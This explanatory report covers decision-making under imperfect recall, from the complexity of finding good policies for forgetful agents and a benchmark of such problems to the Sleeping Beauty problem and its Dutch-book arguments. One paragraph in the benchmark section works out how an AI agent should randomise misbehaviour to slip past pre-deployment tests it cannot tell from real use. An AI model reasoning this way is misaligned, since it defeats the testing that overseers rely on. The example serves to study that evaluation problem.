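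An agent that remembers everything can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. For a forgetful agent, Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some policy reaches a given value, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems for which nobody expects one. This holds even with a single observation and a tree three levels deep. Most researchers think the complexity classes NP and ZPP are different, and if they are, no method can get within any chosen error of the best value in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in one over the error. The problem stays NP-hard even without the driver's particular kind of forgetfulness, when no observation recurs on one path.

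A plan that merely passes the causal thirder's test is easier to find than the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the plans that pass are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of the polynomial, the points at which no small permitted shift of probability improves the value to first order. An agent can look for one by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes to its policy that raise the value. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, summarise what is known about how long the search takes. At coarse precision, finding such a plan takes polynomial time. So does finding one that passes the narrow hybrid's test, if the number of actions per observation is bounded. At very fine precision, both tasks are complete for classes of local search problems (CLS for the causal test and PLS for the narrow hybrid's) for which no efficient method is known.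 No efficient method is known for finding the best plan overall, even at coarse precision.

An agent with a large problem may thus have to settle for a plan that passes a local test, and the examples above show how bad such a plan can be. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first benchmark for measuring how often that happens in practice, with 61 problems of three types.

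One type concerns privacy. A medical AI system looking for blood donors needs to ask about HIV status and medical history, and people may refuse to answer unless the system deletes what it learns about anyone it turns down. In the benchmark version, the candidates form a network in which the suitable ones are in connected groups. The agent picks one candidate per round and scores for each different suitable candidate it finds. It remembers the suitable candidates it has picked but completely forgets the unsuitable ones, so it may pick the same unsuitable person again. When the network is a grid, the task is a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss.

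Another type of case involves testing an AI system in simulations that it must not be able to tell from the real thing. For example, suppose an agent gets 10 if it misbehaves after deployment and 1 if it behaves. Before deploying it, the tester runs a test with probability 4/5, and if the agent passes, runs one more with the same probability. Misbehaving in a test ends the process with 0. If the agent behaves with probability $g$ each time, its policy is worth $(10 - 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)$. The best $g$ is about 0.55, which is worth 2.43 to the agent. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but a causal thirder with that policy has no reason to deviate, because misbehaving now is worth 2 and behaving just once is worth 1.8.

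The remaining problems are random decision trees, included as a check against hand-picked cases. The largest trees in the benchmark have over 20 million nodes. Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with several local methods, which only look for KKT points. These included gradient descent, an adaptive variant called AMSGrad, and regret matching, which keeps a running score of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture and plays actions in proportion to their positive scores. They set a four-hour limit for most problems and ran each local method from 12 random starting points.

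| Method | Share of problems on which it converged | Share on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ (negative scores reset to zero) | 90.2% | 70.5% |

If anything, the comparison favours the gradient methods, since the table uses the best of 4 settings for gradient descent and the best of 27 for AMSGrad, while regret matching has nothing to tune. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, Gurobi and regret matching+ both reached a value of 10.38, but Gurobi took over four minutes and regret matching+ about one second. On one with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a value of only 6.41 when it reached its time limit, while all the local methods found 8.54.

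In the individual results that Tewolde and colleagues list, the local methods found the true optimum in every case where Gurobi finished and so established it. This is encouraging, but Gurobi finished only on small problems. On a random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi hadn't finished after four hours but had found a plan worth 0.69, while gradient descent reached 0.55 and the other local methods 0.65. The benchmark paper also includes a problem constructed so that gradient descent and regret matching settle on a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one.

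## Sleeping Beauty's bets

Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? The philosopher Adam Elga made the question famous in 2000, and *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) traces an earlier version to Arnold Zuboff in 1990.

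Like the absent-minded driver, Beauty can have the same observation twice. But the coin alone determines how often she wakes, whereas the driver's own choices affected how many junctions he saw. This makes her case a cleaner test of how to combine beliefs with bets.

Halvers answer 1/2 because, they argue, Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up in exactly this situation, so she has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3. Elga argues for this by supposing that the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, which makes no relevant difference. If they told Beauty that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the toss would still be to come. And if the coin lands tails, she has no more reason to think it is Monday than Tuesday. So "Monday and heads", "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" are equally likely, at 1/3 each. Double halvers accept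 both of Elga's premises but deny that Beauty should update by conditionalising when she learns that it is Monday.

Frequencies don't settle whether Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, the coin would land heads in about 500 of the 1,000 experiments, but only about 500 of the 1,500 awakenings would follow heads. As Armstrong points out, each side can choose the count that suits it. Betting looks more promising as a test, because a person with the wrong probabilities ought to lose money.

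### A certain loss of five dollars

The philosopher R. A. Briggs published the best-known bets in 2010. In DiGiovanni's version, from *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the researchers offer Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The sums below are in dollars, and ε is a small sweetener, say ten cents.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
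| Awakening bet, each time | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| Total if she takes every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

On tails she collects the 5 twice, which still leaves her 5 short. If she accepts every bet, she loses almost 5 however the coin lands.

It matters that the researchers make the offer at every awakening. If they made it only on Monday and Beauty knew this, she would know from the offer that it was Monday. A thirder would then put heads at ½ and turn the bet down. A Dutch book is supposed to expose a fault in the agent's reasoning, so the bookmaker can't rely on hiding the terms.

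Everyone accepts Sunday's bet, which is worth 3ε/2 to anyone who thinks the coin is fair. They disagree about the awakening bet. On tails, Beauty counts the winnings from both awakenings if she follows EDT, and only those from the present one if she follows CDT.

| Beauty's decision theory and beliefs | What accepting is worth to her | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, thirding | ⅓(−20 + ε) + ⅔ × 2(5 + ε) = 5ε/3 | Yes |
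| CDT, thirding | ⅓(−20 + ε) + ⅔(5 + ε) = −10/3 + ε | No |
| EDT, double halving | ½(−20 + ε) + ½ × 2(5 + ε) = −5 + 3ε/2 | No |
| CDT, halving | ½(−20 + ε) + ½(5 + ε) = −7.5 + ε | No |

Only the thirder who follows EDT takes both bets. Even if she foresees the trap on Sunday, this doesn't help her unless she can bind herself to refuse the awakening bet. She knows she will accept that bet whatever she does on Sunday, and Sunday's bet still adds 3ε/2 to her expectation, so she takes it. The awakening bet alone has an expected loss of nearly 5 when judged from Sunday, and adding Sunday's bet makes that loss certain.

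The causal halver escapes this book but not the one that Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004, which turns the bets round.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 + 2ε | 15 + ε |
| Awakening bet, each time | 10 + ε | −10 + ε |
| Total if she takes every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

At an awakening, the causal halver values the second bet at ½(10 + ε) + ½(−10 + ε) = ε, and accepts. She leaves out the other 10 she loses on tails, because her present choice doesn't cause that loss. The other three agents refuse. Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep under the same regime as Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does and has to make the same offer whenever they both wake.

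The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends the causal halver. It considers a bet that wins 60 on heads and loses 40 at each awakening on tails. A halver who follows EDT values the bet at ½ × 60 − ½ × 80 = −10 and declines. The post argues that she is wrong to decline, because a rational agent should go by what her act causes. On this view, the fact that a bookmaker can exploit causal halvers doesn't show that they are irrational, just as winning less in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that two-boxers are. This position is consistent, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use bets to choose between halving and thirding.

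Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also have doubts about Hitchcock's argument. They still want to support thirding, so they build another book that avoids those doubts. It works against the older kind of halver, who raises her probability for heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. In a simple book of this kind, she might bet 15 on tails at even odds on Sunday. On Monday, after the researchers tell her the day, she accepts a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails, which is fair at 2/3. She loses 5 overall either way. The researchers offer each bet exactly once, so it makes no difference whether she follows CDT or EDT. A double halver would refuse the Monday bet because her probability for heads is still ½.

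### One formula for all four agents

The results in the tables follow a pattern. Let a world $w$ have probability $P(w)$ and contain $N_w$ awakenings, and let a bet pay $x_w$ at each of them. Judged on Sunday, a policy of accepting is worth

$$\sum_w P(w)\,N_w\,x_w .$$

A causal thirder weights each world by $P(w)N_w$ and counts the payoff once, while a double halver who follows EDT weights it by $P(w)$ and counts the payoff $N_w$ times. Both get the Sunday sum, up to a positive constant. A causal halver leaves out $N_w$, and a thirder who follows EDT includes it twice. This double-counting error also occurs when many copies consult an unreliable calculator.

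The gap grows quickly with the number of awakenings. If tails led to a thousand awakenings, it would make sense on Sunday to risk losing up to 1,000 if the coin lands heads in order to win 1 at each tails awakening. A causal halver would risk only 1, while a thirder following EDT would risk up to a million.

The formula also shows why no bookmaker can use bets of this kind to guarantee a loss for a causal thirder or an EDT double halver. Each bet they accept has a positive expected value as judged on Sunday, so any collection of these bets does too and can't lose in every world. This still holds when they update on a fact about the world. If a bookmaker offers a bet only when $E$ is true, and the bet has a positive expected value given $E$, then its expected value on Sunday is $P(E)$ times that positive value.

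So a betting argument that favours "thirder odds" need not favour the thirder's beliefs. *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* argues for thirding from the growth of a gambler's wealth, and a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose Beauty stakes a fraction $f$ of her money on tails, at even odds, whenever she wakes. Her expected rate of growth is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big((1+f)^2\big),$$

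which is highest at $f = 1/3$. Someone betting just once at even odds would stake that fraction if she thought tails had probability 2/3, so Beauty should bet like a thirder. But a double halver who follows EDT maximises the very same expression. She gives tails a probability of ½ and remembers that on tails the bet multiplies her money twice.

All this assumes that the payoffs from different awakenings add up. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) proves that in such additive games a causal thirder always maximises her expected payout as judged in advance, while a causal halver sometimes fails to. Conitzer doesn't think this settles what to believe, and he warns that in other games an agent may act strangely for reasons that have nothing to do with her beliefs.

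Suppose Beauty has a button at each awakening. On heads, pressing it costs her 1. On tails, pressing it on both days wins her 10 in total, but pressing it on only one day costs her 1. Always pressing is worth ½(−1) + ½(10) = 4.5. But a causal thirder who expects not to press at the other awakening calculates that pressing now would lose her 1 on either heads or tails, so she never presses. If Beauty follows the narrow hybrid, she compares pressing at every awakening with never pressing, and so she presses.

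*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causal thirders in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. Combined with Hitchcock's Dutch book, this gives an argument against CDT itself, and combined with Briggs's, an argument for halving. The paper suggests that the loss arises because a follower of CDT lets her choice depend on outcomes she knows to be impossible. In the button example, such an outcome is pressing on one tails day but not the other. The two awakenings are identical, so she will never do this unless she randomises.

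### Why the narrow hybrid keeps to the plan

EDT with double halving is the narrow version of the hybrid, and its agreement with the Sunday plan isn't special to coins and sleeping drugs. Take any existing policy $\pi$ and an observation $o$, and consider replacing the policy's instruction for $o$ with some action or lottery $\alpha$. The value of the changed policy, judged in advance, splits into two parts:

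$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi_{o\mapsto\alpha}) = P(E_o)\sum_{w}P(w\mid E_o)\,U(w,\pi_{o\mapsto\alpha}) \;+\sum_{w\,\text{without}\,o}P(w)\,U(w,\pi_{o\mapsto\alpha}).$$

The sum on the far right covers the worlds in which nobody observes $o$. Nobody in those worlds uses the instruction for $o$, so changing it doesn't affect the sum. Changing it doesn't affect $P(E_o)$ either, because an agent who arrives at $o$ for the first time can't yet have acted on its instruction for $o$. The remaining quantity is the one that the narrow hybrid maximises. Any $\alpha$ it chooses on observing $o$ is therefore also the best instruction for $o$ as judged beforehand, given the rest of the policy.

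Beauty can also assign probabilities to which day it is without changing the result. She splits her ½ credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, accepting Briggs's second bet at both awakenings brings 10 + 2ε in total, and she credits this whole amount to her choice whichever day it is. Each day therefore contributes ¼(10 + 2ε), and the two together give the same ½(10 + 2ε) as before. The result stays the same because she divides her credence by the number of awakenings but counts the full payoff at each one.

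Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy passes the test of EDT with double halving exactly when each of its instructions is the best one, given all the others. A policy can meet this condition without being the best overall, as in their game with "always R, then Y". Beauty has only one observation in the standard case, so there the two conditions are equivalent.

Beauty can plan across awakenings and still update on what the day reveals about the coin. Suppose the researchers tell her the day at each awakening. "Someone wakes and hears that it is Monday" is true on both heads and tails, so the narrow hybrid leaves heads at ½. It values Briggs's second bet at ½(−20 + ε) + ½(5 + ε), which is about −7.5, and refuses it. "Someone wakes and hears that it is Tuesday" is false on heads, so the hybrid assigns tails probability 1 and accepts the bet. These choices match the best policy on Sunday,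 which was to refuse on Monday and accept on Tuesday, for an expected gain of about 2.5.

The proof requires that the act make no difference in worlds where the observation doesn't occur. If someone predicted Beauty's answer and paid her based on that prediction in a world where she never woke, the sum on the far right would vary with $\alpha$, and the agent would be wrong to drop it. This happens in counterfactual mugging.

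The proof also requires Beauty's decision to be correlated with those of all the instances that make her observation, and with no others. DiGiovanni discusses two ways this can fail. The correlation can extend to instances with different observations, as in a Dutch book found by Conitzer, which works when those awakenings are similar enough for Beauty to expect the same choice at each. It can also be missing between instances with the same observation, as in DiGiovanni's imagined case of people who are in the same situation but may still choose differently.

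In his example, ten people are in a room. God picks one of them at random and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in red is offered a bet that pays them 1 + C if the coin landed heads and costs them 1 if it landed tails. For the group as a whole, a policy of accepting is worth ½(1 + C) − ½ × 10, so people should accept only if C is above 9.

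A double halver in red puts heads at ½, since somebody would be wearing red either way. Suppose she cares about everyone's money equally. If her accepting were conclusive evidence that all the others in red accept too, she would use the right threshold. But they reason alike without being perfect duplicates, and unconscious differences might lead some of them to choose differently. Say that on tails her accepting raises the number of others she expects to accept by $9r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. Then accepting is worth ½(1 + C) − ½(1 + 9r) to her, and she accepts whenever C is above $9r$. If $r$ is ½, she accepts whenever C is above 4.5.

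Thirding doesn't solve her problem. A thirder puts heads at 1/11, because ten times as many people wear red on tails, so her threshold is $9 + 90r$. That is right when the decisions are unconnected but far too cautious when they match. At any $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, neither rule for counting people gives the group's threshold of 9. An agent could still find the group's threshold by asking which instruction would be best for everyone in red to follow, but then it would be planning for people whose choices it doesn't expect to match its own.

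### What the awakened selves want

So far, we have assumed that Beauty wants to maximize her total winnings across all awakenings. This is natural if the money goes into one bank account for her to spend later, but less so if the machine from the first section creates one or two people who never meet. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* starts from this observation. He declines to say what probability Beauty should assign to heads, and asks only what she should do, given what she values.

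At every awakening, Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay for it depends on her values.

| What she cares about | Value of buying at price £x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| The total over all awakenings | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average over awakenings | ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, "psychologically" selfish | ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x | £1/2 |
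| Herself, "physically" selfish | ½(1 − x) − ¼x = ½ − 3x/4 | £2/3 |

A Beauty with no interest in anybody's welfare, such as one who gives every penny to a single cause, also cares about the total. She pays what a causal thirder would, and the Beauty who cares about the average pays what a causal halver would, although both use ½ as the probability of heads.

Armstrong separates the two kinds of selfishness by naming the possible people. On tails, both Sleeping Beauty and Snow White exist. On heads, only one of them does, with equal chances. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever of them exists on heads, because that person is just like her. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she ignores losses in a heads world that contains only Snow White. This halves her expected loss on heads and raises her price to match the thirder's odds. Thirders could accept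 her reason, because "Sleeping Beauty exists" is a world fact that is certain on tails and only 50% likely on heads, and anyone who conditions on it puts heads at 1/3.

If Beauty cares about the average and includes other people in it, the most she should pay for the coupon oddly depends on how many of them there are. With Ω other people, none affected by the coupon, buying it changes the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails and by −x/(1 + Ω) on heads, so the highest price is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 1/2 with no other people and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the population grows. Armstrong compares this with a familiar complaint about the self-sampling assumption, that its probabilities change with the choice of reference class.

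Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that an agent can commit her later selves to a decision, as long as they remember the commitment and share her preferences. This covers the Beauties who care about totals and averages in the original story, where a Sunday self can do the planning. The second, which he adds for people whom a machine creates from nothing, is that how a problem came about shouldn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. Selfish Beauties don't share one another's preferences, so they need a third principle, that agents should act alike in two situations if the possible joint decisions and everyone's payoffs from them are the same. Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could object to this last principle, since treating the agents' decisions as joint already leans towards EDT.

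For agents who aren't identical, he replaces the assumption that they act alike with "self-confirming linkings". A linking restricts which combinations of decisions two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if both agents would make it true by believing it. "We will decide the same way" is self-confirming for two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, because both then cooperate. "We will decide in opposite ways" is not, because the copies would reason from it identically and do the same thing. An agent that follows Anthropic Decision Theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do likewise, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary, non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds.

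The agents can differ a little and still cooperate. Suppose each Beauty independently has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. They can still link their decisions, so that they decide alike, at any price below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5p. With larger differences, they may disagree about who should get most of the gains. Armstrong says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing the gains, and he doesn't supply one.

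He therefore objects that the Dutch books assume Beauty adds up the money across awakenings. Suppose she instead cares about the average and counts Sunday's winnings in full for each awakened self. If she takes all of Hitchcock's bets, she considers herself about 5 down on heads but about 5 up on tails, because each tails self has 15 from Sunday and has lost only 10. The bookmaker still profits either way, but she doesn't regard the bets as a certain loss.

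Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool in these cases, because the usual betting arguments no longer force people to have definite probabilities. But his theory is compatible with several ways of assigning probabilities to the worlds, and Beauty can update each of them in the usual way when she gets evidence. In the standard case, his theory therefore does what the hybrid design does, with the agent's concern for her copies included in $U$.

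### Is the sure loss a mistake?

DiGiovanni defends the agent that does worst in Briggs's bets, the one that follows EDT and updates on self-locating information. If Beauty can commit on Sunday to a policy for the whole experiment, she has no self-locating information to update on, sees that taking both bets loses money, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't commit, she takes Sunday's bet, falls asleep, and wakes to the second offer. DiGiovanni thinks she should accept it, and that losing money on the two bets together doesn't show this decision to be wrong.

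Taken alone, the arithmetic at the awakening supports him. Beauty already holds Sunday's bet, so she can no longer refuse every bet. Refusing now leaves her about 15 ahead on heads and about 15 behind on tails, while accepting leaves her about 5 behind either way. A thirder expects ⅓ × 15 − ⅔ × 15 = −5 from refusing, so by her beliefs accepting is fairly priced insurance before the sweeteners are counted, and the sweeteners favour accepting.

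DiGiovanni considers the objection that an agent who commits to ignore her updated beliefs doesn't really hold them. He replies that EDT tells an agent to choose the best of the *available* acts. If she doesn't perform an act because a commitment has removed it, she isn't failing to use her beliefs, and she does use them whenever she still has a choice. He has no refutation for someone who simply holds that every decision should fit the best advance plan. But he thinks the Dutch book was supposed to give an independent reason for that principle, and that it persuades only people who already accept the principle.

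This defence makes Beauty's design unstable, in the sense that she would not endorse keeping it. Judged on Sunday, the ability to refuse the second bet is worth nearly 5 to her, so she would pay almost that much for a pill that made her refuse. The narrow hybrid would gain nothing from the pill. DiGiovanni's reply has some force for a person who simply finds herself awake with an offer in front of her. It has less for anyone building an agent, because the builder, like Beauty on Sunday, can still choose the policy. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues similarly think that AI systems and teams should judge each action by its effect on the value of the whole game as seen from the start. They add a technical reason, which is that an agent reasoning from within the game must form beliefs about being in situations its own policy never leads to, and the formulas for those beliefs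 can end up dividing by zero.

The other part of DiGiovanni's defence is his objection, from the first section, to fitting beliefs to a decision theory. Someone who faced only one decision in her whole life, with no bookmakers and no long run, would presumably still want her probabilities to be reasonable. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people contort their beliefs to bet a certain way instead of just betting that way.

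DiGiovanni then gives a positive argument for updating. To find how likely it is that "I observe $x$" in a world $w$, he multiplies the chance that I exist in $w$ by the chance that, if I do, I am one of the observers who see $x$. He suggests treating myself as equally likely to be any observer in $w$. That gives

$$P(\text{I observe } x \mid w) = P(\text{I exist} \mid w)\times\frac{\text{observers in } w \text{ who see } x}{\text{all observers in } w}.$$

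If I was bound to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the formula gives the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class. If my chance of existing rises in proportion to the number of observers, that number cancels out and the formula gives thirding. If only awakenings in the experiment count as observers, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on the first assumption and 1/3 on the second. A double halver would reject the step that precedes both assumptions, because she thinks "I" was always going to be whoever I am. One commenter complains that DiGiovanni gives no argument that I am equally likely to be each observer. DiGiovanni calls this view only a plausible alternative and has some sympathy with double halving.

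The same commenter compares thirding and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either works, but someone who follows both adds red twice. DiGiovanni answers that the comparison assumes thirding and EDT have the same purpose. He sees thirding as an attempt to describe the world and EDT as an attempt to choose well in it, and he was never trying to produce the odds that look best on Sunday.

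Another commenter argues that agents who expect their later selves to update, or to care only about themselves, have reason to rewrite themselves so that they do neither. Agents that rewrote themselves long ago may then make most decisions, and it would be strange if the correct way to reason were one that hardly anyone used. DiGiovanni accepts that an agent should bind itself in this way, but only to the beliefs it has at the time, after updating on everything it has learned so far. The commenter asks why someone who reaches that point shouldn't act as though she had bound herself at fifteen, since she would have done so if she had known how. DiGiovanni answers that she no longer has the perspective she had at fifteen.

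## Sleeping Beauty with a coloured light in the room

In the usual story, all of Beauty's awakenings feel the same. Suppose instead that she sees a colour when she wakes, and that the colour changes from one day to the next but doesn't depend on the coin. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, calls his version of this story Technicolor Beauty. On Sunday night, Beauty's friend on the research team rolls a fair die. If the result is odd, he leaves a red piece of paper where she will see it on Monday and replaces it with a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, blue comes first. A coloured light in the room would work just as well.

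| Equally likely cases | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, red first | red | asleep |
| Heads, blue first | blue | asleep |
| Tails, red first | red | blue |
| Tails, blue first | blue | red |

When Beauty sees red, she learns the world fact that someone in the experiment sees red. This is certain on tails but has a 1/2 chance on heads. It rules out "heads, blue first" and leaves three equally likely cases, so even a double halver now gives tails a probability of 2/3. Seeing blue would also have moved her to 2/3.

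Titelbaum thinks this settles the original problem too. Just before Beauty looks at the paper, she knows she is about to see either red or blue, and that her probability for heads will be 1/3 in either case. He argues that it should therefore be 1/3 already. A double halver can reply that Beauty conditions on "someone sees red" or "someone sees blue", and both are true if the coin lands tails. Because they overlap, her probability for heads can be 1/3 given each and still be 1/2 overall.

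The reply is consistent, but it lets trivial events change Beauty's credence in heads. Titelbaum complains that under Joseph Halpern's version of double halving, a fly buzzing into the room or a cough in the middle of a question lowers that credence below ½ if Beauty isn't certain the same thing happens at her other awakening.

### The awakening bet with red and blue paper

Briggs's awakening bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 at each awakening on tails, plus a small sweetener ε each time. With coloured paper, Beauty has four possible policies. The values below are this report's own calculations, and they include the sweetener only where it affects the choice.

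| Policy | Value on Sunday | Value given that someone sees red |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse on both colours | 0 | 0 |
| Accept on red only | −2.50 | −3.33 |
| Accept on blue only | −2.50 | +3.33 |
| Accept on both colours | −5 | +5ε/3 |

In the narrow version of the hybrid, Beauty sees red and changes only her instruction for red. Accepting the bet makes her 3.33 worse off whatever she does on blue, so she refuses. Looking at the paper changes her probability for tails but not which bets she accepts. Before she looks, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts the gain from two awakenings. Afterwards, she gives it 2/3 and counts the gain from one. If the bet pays $x_H$ on heads and $x_T$ at each tails awakening, she accepts in both cases exactly when $x_H + 2x_T$ is positive.

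In the wide version, when Beauty sees red, she updates on the fact that someone sees red. The best policy is then to refuse the bet on red and accept it on blue, so she refuses. When she sees blue, the best policy is to refuse on blue and accept on red, so she also refuses. She keeps her money, but at each awakening she wrongly expects to accept the bet at the other one.

A Beauty who understands her own reasoning can't expect that, because the two situations differ only in the name of the colour. Suppose she therefore plans across both colours but considers only policies that treat them alike. She gives "heads, red first" a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3. If she accepts, she loses 20 in the first case and gains 10 over the two days in the second. Weighted by probability, these cancel and leave only the sweetener, so she accepts on both red and blue. If she also took Sunday's bet, she loses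 almost 5 however the coin lands. She is making the same bets as a thirder who follows EDT.

Her mistake comes from dropping the world "heads, blue first", where a policy of accepting on both colours loses 20. That world had a probability of ¼ on Sunday, which accounts for the whole difference of 5 between the two columns. The narrow version can safely ignore it because nobody in that world uses the instruction for red.

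### White, black and grey rooms

In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) found a sure loss of this kind in a related story. Beauty now wakes on both days, with her memory wiped in between. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. If a second fair coin lands on "grey", Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one.

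The bookmaker offers one bet before the experiment and another at every awakening in a white or black room.

| | Second coin lands grey | Second coin lands opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −24 | 9 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the opening bet, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely coin combinations include exactly one white room, and the fourth has none. Halvers and thirders therefore agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3.

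If she follows CDT, she values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses. If she follows EDT, she reasons that accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one, so she expects to win 18 on "opposite". The bet is then worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, and she accepts it. She does the same in a black room. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting this bet is −3.

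Conitzer attributes the error to a biased sample of black rooms. Being in a white room rules out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday, the only case in which she loses by accepting in a black room. She still counts what her black-room self wins in the other cases.

Conitzer could have used Technicolor Beauty, but some halvers would have disputed the probabilities. They treat the present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings in the actual world. On heads, if the first room is red, Beauty's only awakening is red and the draw is certain to be red, whereas on tails the chance is only ½. This keeps heads at ½ after she sees red, so these halvers would refuse the bet in the previous section. In the three-room story, every world has two awakenings, so the same method gives 2/3 for "opposite". Beauty could avoid this figure by leaving grey rooms out of her reference class, but Conitzer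 finds this hard to justify except by pointing to the bets.

The loss depends on a link between her white-room and black-room decisions, but the link needn't be perfect. Suppose accepting in a white room raises her probability of accepting in a black one by $r$. The bet is then worth ⅔(9 + 9r) − 8 = −2 + 6r to her, so she accepts whenever $r$ is above 1/3. Briggs's bet with coloured paper requires an almost perfect link, because its sweetener is too small to change her decision otherwise.

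Conitzer's result weakens a popular defence of halving. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still answers Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that Beauty should follow EDT instead of CDT. Following EDT protects a halver when all her awakenings are alike, but in Conitzer's case a halver who follows EDT can still lose. A thirder who follows CDT remains safe even when the awakenings differ. Conitzer's result about additive games covers this case too, provided she knows the bets in advance and the bookmaker offers the same bet whenever she has the same information.

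Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces the forgetful woman with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. Each twin wakes alone with probability ¼, and both wake with probability ½. Each reasons as before, and the account loses 2 for certain. Conitzer admits that it is less clear whether a pair's sure loss shows that either person is irrational, since rational players can both do badly in a prisoner's dilemma. But the twins, unlike the players in that game, have the same aim.

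### Avoiding the loss

Beauty could deny that her choice on one colour tells her anything about her choice on the other. She could choose a policy before she sees the colour and then stick to it. Or she could count more instances as herself. In *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld suggests, roughly, identifying with everything whose behaviour is perfectly correlated with one's own.

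An agent can avoid bad bets by refusing too much, so a fair test should include a bet worth accepting. The button from the discussion of causal thirders is one such bet. On tails, Beauty wins 10 if she presses it on both days but loses 1 if she presses it on only one. On heads, she loses 1 if she presses it. This time she also has the coloured paper. Suppose she starts with a policy of never pressing.

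| How Beauty decides | Briggs's awakening bet, with paper | Conitzer's second bet | The button, with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the colour, then picks one act for both colours | 5ε/3, accepts | 4, accepts | 6.33, presses |
| Updates on the colour, holds her act on the other colour fixed | −3.33, refuses | −2, refuses | −1, doesn't press |
| Chooses a policy before seeing the colour | −5, refuses | −3, refuses | 4.50, presses |
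| Identifies with every awakening that acts as she does | −5, refuses | −3, refuses | 4.50, presses |

Conitzer finds it implausible to deny the link. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. He grants that a brain scan might show that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones. But a scan might equally show that the colour of the room doesn't affect how she decides, and the Dutch book is a problem for EDT if it works in even one such case.

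This is a good objection to a belief that the narrow hybrid doesn't have to hold. It holds its other instructions fixed by definition, and a designer can build an agent that does this whatever it thinks about its other instances. The narrow Beauty presses the button when there is no paper, but with the paper she can no longer change both awakenings at once. She therefore stays with her old policy and ends up 4.50 worse off because of an irrelevant scrap of paper.

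Choosing the policy before seeing the colour gives the best result in all three problems. Beauty doesn't have to plan from Sunday's point of view, since she could choose on waking, before she opens her eyes. But she must not update on a world fact. When she sees red, she acts on a policy that still gives weight to "heads, blue first", although she knows that this didn't happen. If she treats every world fact this way, she becomes a fully updateless agent. To remain a hybrid, she needs a rule for which facts to disregard when choosing a policy. That rule can't be "update on every world fact", because "someone sees red" is a world fact that she has to disregard.

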